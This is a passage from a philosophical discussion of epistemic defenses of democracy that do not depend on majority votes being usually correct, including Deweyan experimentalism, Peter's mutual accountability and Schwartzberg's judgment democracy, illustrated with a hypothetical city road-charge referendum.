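Marta has no neutral evidence that the referendum was right about the road charge, and Ines won't simply trust her judgment. But Marta may not need to persuade her. Several philosophers defend democracy without claiming that a vote usually picks the correct option. If one of these defenses succeeds, Marta can defend her referendum without arguing about *r*, although Owen and Ruth may be able to defend their positions the same way.

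### Expecting mistakes and correcting them

The American philosopher John Dewey saw democracy as a way for a society to investigate its own problems. Elizabeth Anderson develops his view in *The epistemology of democracy* (2006). She prefers it to Condorcet's jury theorem and the theorem about diverse problem-solvers because it covers more of what democracies do. People discuss a question as well as vote on it, and if they dislike the result they can protest or vote against the government at the next election. Anderson treats elections and protests as feedback. Schwartzberg reports Anderson's objection that theories that treat the majority as almost infallible can't explain why dissent is useful after a decision. If Ines and the other opponents had all changed their minds on the night of the count, the city might never have found out what the charge was doing to night workers.

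In *Experimental Democracy*, Gerlsbeck (2013) uses a similar standard, judging political systems by whether we can expect them to make progress over time, even if they often get things wrong. He doubts that any single way of deciding is reliable on every question, so he would let a country use several, all under democratic control.

A simple model shows how a city could make progress despite bad first decisions. Suppose it reviews the road charge every two years, and its only options are to have the charge or not. If the current policy is wrong, a review replaces it with probability *c*. If the current policy is right, a review mistakenly reverses it with probability *m*. In the long run, the share of the time that the city has the right policy is

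*c* / (*c* + *m*)

If *c* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.1, the city has the right policy 75 per cent of the time, even if the original referendum did worse than a coin toss. Marta no longer has to claim anything about *r*, but she does have to claim that *c* is larger than *m*. If reviews are as likely to undo a good policy as a bad one, the city will have the right policy only half the time, however many reviews it holds. So she has moved her claim about reliability from the referendum to the reviews.

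The new claim allows more disagreement, at least at first. With these figures, Ines's confidence in a charge should rise only from 0.20 to 0.24 when it survives one review. It should reach 0.47 if the charge survives five independent reviews, and 0.76 if it survives ten. People who trust the reviews should therefore come to accept old laws even if they reject new ones. Yet some disputes, such as that over abortion, have lasted through decades of elections.

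### Recognising a mistake

A review also needs some way to tell a wrong policy from a right one. In Anderson's example of a law against pollution, as Schwartzberg explains it, success depends partly on consequences, such as whether the law reduces pollution to an acceptable level at an acceptable cost. But citizens use democratic procedures to decide whether pollution is a public concern, how much it matters and whether the results are good enough. Instruments can show that the law failed to clean the air. But if the air is cleaner and people disagree about whether that was worth the cost, the voters must decide again, though their judgement was already in doubt.

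*Epistemic Democracy Without Truth* (Fuerstein 2019) sets out Dewey's more ambitious answer. An inquiry begins when people are persistently dissatisfied with some part of their common life. A proposed reform is a hypothesis that they would be more satisfied living under it, which they can test only by trying it. Satisfaction in Dewey's sense requires more than pleasure, because people must still endorse the reform after they have learned about it and thought it over. A policy is correct if people across society would be satisfied with it in this sense. A majority can therefore be wrong about what it will come to endorse, but beyond what people would endorse there is no further truth about whether the policy is correct.

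Fuerstein's main example is same-sex marriage in the United States. In 2004 Americans opposed it by 60 per cent to 31, and by 2019 they supported it by 61 per cent to 31. He says the arguments for equality had hardly changed since the 1960s. In his view, people changed their minds because they had lived with openly gay neighbours and under laws that gave gay people more rights. Some of the opposition also rested on the prediction that children would suffer, which psychologists now widely reject.

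Experience can test that prediction for everyone. The change in attitudes is harder to use as evidence. Someone who thinks that God has settled what marriage is can accept the polling figures and conclude that most Americans have got used to something wrong. She rejects Dewey's standard, about which people can reasonably disagree.

It can also be unclear whose satisfaction counts. Stockholm tried a congestion charge for seven months in 2006. Opinion in the city became more favourable, and a narrow majority there voted to keep the charge, but most voters in the surrounding municipalities that held their own referendums opposed it. The share of residents who are satisfied can also rise without anyone changing their mind. If 55,000 of a city's 100,000 residents are content with a road charge, and 10,000 of the others move away because of it, the share who are content rises from 55 to 61 per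 cent.

Dewey's view gives Ines a better standing than the jury theorem does. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* observes that the standard account of epistemic democracy tends to treat lasting dissent as error, and that this has led some people to Dewey. On his view, if Ines still thinks the charge is unfair after paying it for two years, her complaint is evidence against the policy, and losing the vote is no reason for her to drop it.

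Some decisions offer little chance to learn by trying. Gerlsbeck begins with one that Iceland faced after its banks failed in 2008. Britain and the Netherlands had compensated their citizens for money lost in an Icelandic bank's Icesave accounts, and they wanted Iceland to repay them. Iceland's parliament accepted a deal, but the president vetoed it and voters then rejected it in a referendum. In 2013 a court ruled that European law had not required Iceland to guarantee the payments. The ruling answered a legal question, but nobody could rerun the crisis to see how Iceland would have fared if it had paid, or observe whether it had a moral duty to pay.

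Frequent mistakes are also more tolerable on some subjects than on others. In *Democratic epistemology and democratic morality*, Lever and Chin contrast the tax rate that would maximise national income with the safety of nuclear reactors. A country can try several tax rates, but it can't plan to learn reactor safety from a series of accidents.

### Could a panel correct itself?

Owen could adopt this whole scheme. His panel would publish its forecasts, survey the residents every two years and change the charge if it was working badly. The same formula would apply, and he might claim a higher *c* and a lower *m* than Marta, because experts are better at reading air monitors and traffic counts.

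Fuerstein replies that experts lack some of the knowledge they need. Many economists who think about workers replaced by machines are interested in a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. That proposal treats the problem mainly as lost income, but some of these workers have also lost a sense of purpose and a community. Fuerstein thinks no group of experts could understand the problem properly without continual contact with the people who have it.

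Owen can arrange such contact without giving anyone a vote, but getting the panel to act on what it hears is harder. A panel that reviews its own decisions can find reasons to ignore a survey. An elected council can too, but residents can remove the council, which is a good reason to let them dismiss the panel as well. Gerlsbeck's proposal allows for this, since experts such as Owen's panel could make some decisions as long as citizens kept control of the system.

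The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson likewise give democracy the job of choosing and monitoring other institutions, and they say this requires no independent standard of correct decisions. Schwartzberg objects that, on their view, democracy has a claim to rule only if it does this job effectively, so they still have to show that it does.

Ruth could also hold regular elections among the people who pass her test. *Democracy and Epistemic Egalitarianism* (Gerber, 2021) describes Anderson's evidence against that kind of exclusion, which comes from community forests in South Asia. Women there knew which tree species were best and where people were cutting wood illegally. One reason the communities managed their forests badly was that they ignored what the women knew. Anderson argues that giving women equal power over the rules would help to correct this.

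Gerber answers that unequal communities can monitor themselves well too. Irrigation systems in southern Switzerland have worked since the thirteenth century, although women there got the vote only in 1970. This is strong evidence that a community can correct practical mistakes while excluding half its adults. Everyone could see whether the water reached the fields, but the people in power had much less reason to notice that excluding women was a mistake.

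### When nobody has the standing to settle the question

Peter's argument, which doesn't rely on progress, applies to questions on which nobody is entitled to tell others what to believe. In her example, a committee of experts and politicians has studied a proposed minimum wage. Some members believe it would significantly increase unemployment and others don't, and discussion reveals no mistake on either side. The same disagreement exists in parliament, universities, newspapers and families.

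Like Ebeling, Peter thinks that people who regard each other as epistemic peers should become less confident when they disagree. She adds that their reason to do so comes from each other's claims as well as from the studies, and she calls this relationship mutual accountability. She argues that it is valuable even when it leaves people with less accurate beliefs. In her view, if no one has the authority to settle a question, a decision about it is legitimate if and only if people reached it through proper deliberation.

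Peter doesn't have to claim that such decisions are usually right, so she can set aside disputed views about them. But she needs to know that nobody has authority on the question, which people also dispute. Owen thinks transport economists have authority on the road charge, at least on its effects. Marta would have to assess how good the economists are before she could answer him. If they have this authority, Peter's own dilemma favours leaving the questions it covers to them.

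The convergence constraint applies to Peter's view before the vote, because the discussion gives Ines a reason to change her mind and the result doesn't. Suppose Ines is 80 per cent confident that the charge is wrong and Paul is 80 per cent confident that it is right. If they regard each other as peers who judged independently, both should end up close to 50 per cent. Peter allows that people may still disagree and each have some justification. But if Ines and Paul remain as confident as they were, either they haven't responded to each other properly or they aren't peers in Peter's sense.

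Peter's argument could also work inside Owen's panel. If nine experts split five to four after careful discussion, they are peers whom nobody can correct, and they could vote among themselves. Peter would say that when the disagreement extends to the public, the public should settle it. That requires members of the public to be the experts' peers on the question, which is plausible if the question is about fairness but less so if it is about exhaust fumes. She suggests in a note that it may be enough for people to give each other's opinions some credibility. This would include far more people, but Ruth could give some credibility to everyone and more to those who pass her test. Peter also leaves open how a group should decide once discussion ends, so her argument doesn't yet require equal votes.

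### What believers are committed to

The philosophers Cheryl Misak and Robert Talisse want an argument that would persuade people who have lost faith in democracy. They take it from Charles Peirce, another American pragmatist, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. To believe that the charge is unfair is to take it to be true that the charge is unfair.
2. Someone who takes a belief to be true has to be open to evidence and arguments about it, including other people's experiences.
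3. She can't rely on the belief unless she lives in a society where important evidence against it would come to light and spread.
4. Democracy best secures such a society, because it allows people to monitor the flow of evidence and to correct it when it fails.

So everyone who holds beliefs has a reason to support democracy, including people who hate its decisions or think most voters are fools. *The Epistemic Aims of Democracy* notes that, on this argument, access to evidence is valuable even without an independent standard of correct policies. Ines can accept all four steps and still think the charge is unfair, because the argument doesn't treat the result of a vote as evidence of anything.

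But the argument depends heavily on its account of belief. Rydenfelt, in *Democracy and Moral Inquiry*, objects that real people hold beliefs in other ways, two of which Peirce himself described. Some cling to their opinions whatever anyone says, and some accept what an authority tells them. Misak suggests that religious people have faith rather than belief, but she admits that a believer who cites a revelation or a sacred book is offering reasons. Rydenfelt replies that such a person responds to evidence, but not the kind Misak's argument requires. The believer might see no need to hear from unbelievers.

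Misak and Talisse chose this starting point because they think the norms of belief are much less controversial than moral principles. Lever and Chin doubt this. People who agree that truth matters may still accept a less accurate political system for the sake of other things, such as procedures that are easy to use or that prevent the worst errors.

The fourth step is the weakest. Lever and Chin ask why Ines's access to evidence should depend on her own political rights, since she might do just as well "if you had political rights and I did not". Talisse insists on democracy because people under an absolute ruler, however wise, might be unable to change policies that kept them from the truth. But this shows only that somebody must be able to restrain the ruler. Ines's vote would hardly ever decide a referendum, so it does very little to keep the newspapers free. If Ruth's voters protected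 free speech as well as the whole city would, Ines could hear the same arguments after losing her vote.

Ruth's voters might not protect it as well, since they would have less reason to defend a newspaper read mainly by people who had failed the test. That worry is sensible, but as a prediction about how the restricted electorate would behave, it needs evidence. Lever and Chin add that democracy doesn't guarantee access to evidence either, because past injustice and events abroad can limit what citizens can monitor.

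Gerber also raises the possibility that equal access to evidence sometimes requires unequal votes. He imagines a referendum on whether to investigate racism in the police. Black citizens have more at stake, because without an investigation people may go on ignoring their testimony. Some theorists think votes should reflect people's stakes, which here would give black citizens' votes more weight. By the same reasoning, the city might give Ines two votes on the road charge and Paul one.

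Misak and Talisse therefore have a strong argument against governments that punish criticism, whether a party or a committee of experts runs them. Their argument is much less effective against Owen and Ruth, who could leave everyone free to speak.

### Citizens as judges

Schwartzberg's own proposal, which she calls judgment democracy, relies on the fewest claims about knowledge. She drops the independent standard from Cohen's three elements but keeps the other two, that votes express judgements and that people adjust those judgements in discussion. Citizens may be judging what is good for themselves, for their community or for everyone. In her view, democratic decisions are legitimate because they come from procedures that treat citizens equally as judges.

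She draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that a society should give equal consideration to each person's interests and presume that adults are the best judges of their own interests unless there is a compelling case to the contrary. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that when objective values aren't plain to everyone, people have only their opinions about them. A majority vote respects those opinions by giving each the same weight.

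Judgment democracy meets both constraints easily. Marta doesn't have to claim that the result is probably correct, so Ines can accept its authority without changing her opinion, and nobody has to check past decisions.

But it is less clear what the voters are doing. Cohen treated other people's beliefs as evidence about the correct policy, which they can't be if there isn't one. Schwartzberg's best reply is that voters may believe in a right answer, and even look for it together, as long as the authority of their decision doesn't depend on finding it.

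Ruth would have trouble using this defence, since it begins with equal respect. She might say that respecting people as judges includes caring whether they judge well, and that her test supplies the compelling case Dahl asks for. Dahl's presumption also concerns people's own interests. Even if Ines knows best how the charge affects her, and Paul knows best how it affects him, in a referendum each of them decides for both. If Schwartzberg answers that citizens deserve equal respect however well they judge, Ruth can't refute her by showing that some people know more. But the defence is then a moral one that no longer depends much on how well citizens judge.

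López-Guerra's lottery is harder to exclude. It gives everyone the same chance of voting, and the people it selects can listen to reasons. Schwartzberg could object that counting everyone's votes affirms their dignity in a way that giving them an equal chance of voting doesn't.

### Why should the result be any good?

A coin toss also treats everyone equally, but Schwartzberg rejects it because political decisions should respond to reasons. She could defend this requirement as a matter of respect, since saying that such decisions tend to be better would bring back a claim about reliability. A defendant would object to a verdict by coin toss even if juries were no more accurate, because nobody would have considered her defence. This explains why the city should listen to Ines, but it gives her no reason to expect a good decision.

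Schwartzberg also wants institutions that help people form careful judgements. To choose between a two-week campaign and a two-month one, the city would need some idea of which helps voters judge better, but it has no way to test that on questions of fairness.

One of the people in Gerlsbeck's account of Iceland worried about the quality of the decision. Before the referendum, she consulted economists, international lawyers and other citizens, and often got contradictory answers. She thought it might have been better "to get somebody who is professional".

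According to judgment democracy, her opinion counted as much as anyone's, which was part of what worried her. Peter could tell her, more usefully, that if the experts were divided, there may have been no professional whose word could settle the matter. Misak and Talisse could point out that she had been free to question all these people and to tell others what she learned.

But Iceland's parliament had accepted the deal, and its members had more time to study it than she did. If she wanted to know whether they were more likely than the voters to be right, she would not find the answer in these defences, which leave out differences in reliability. President Grímsson did address reliability, saying that in the long run you could rely on the people's wisdom "more than on the so-called experts".
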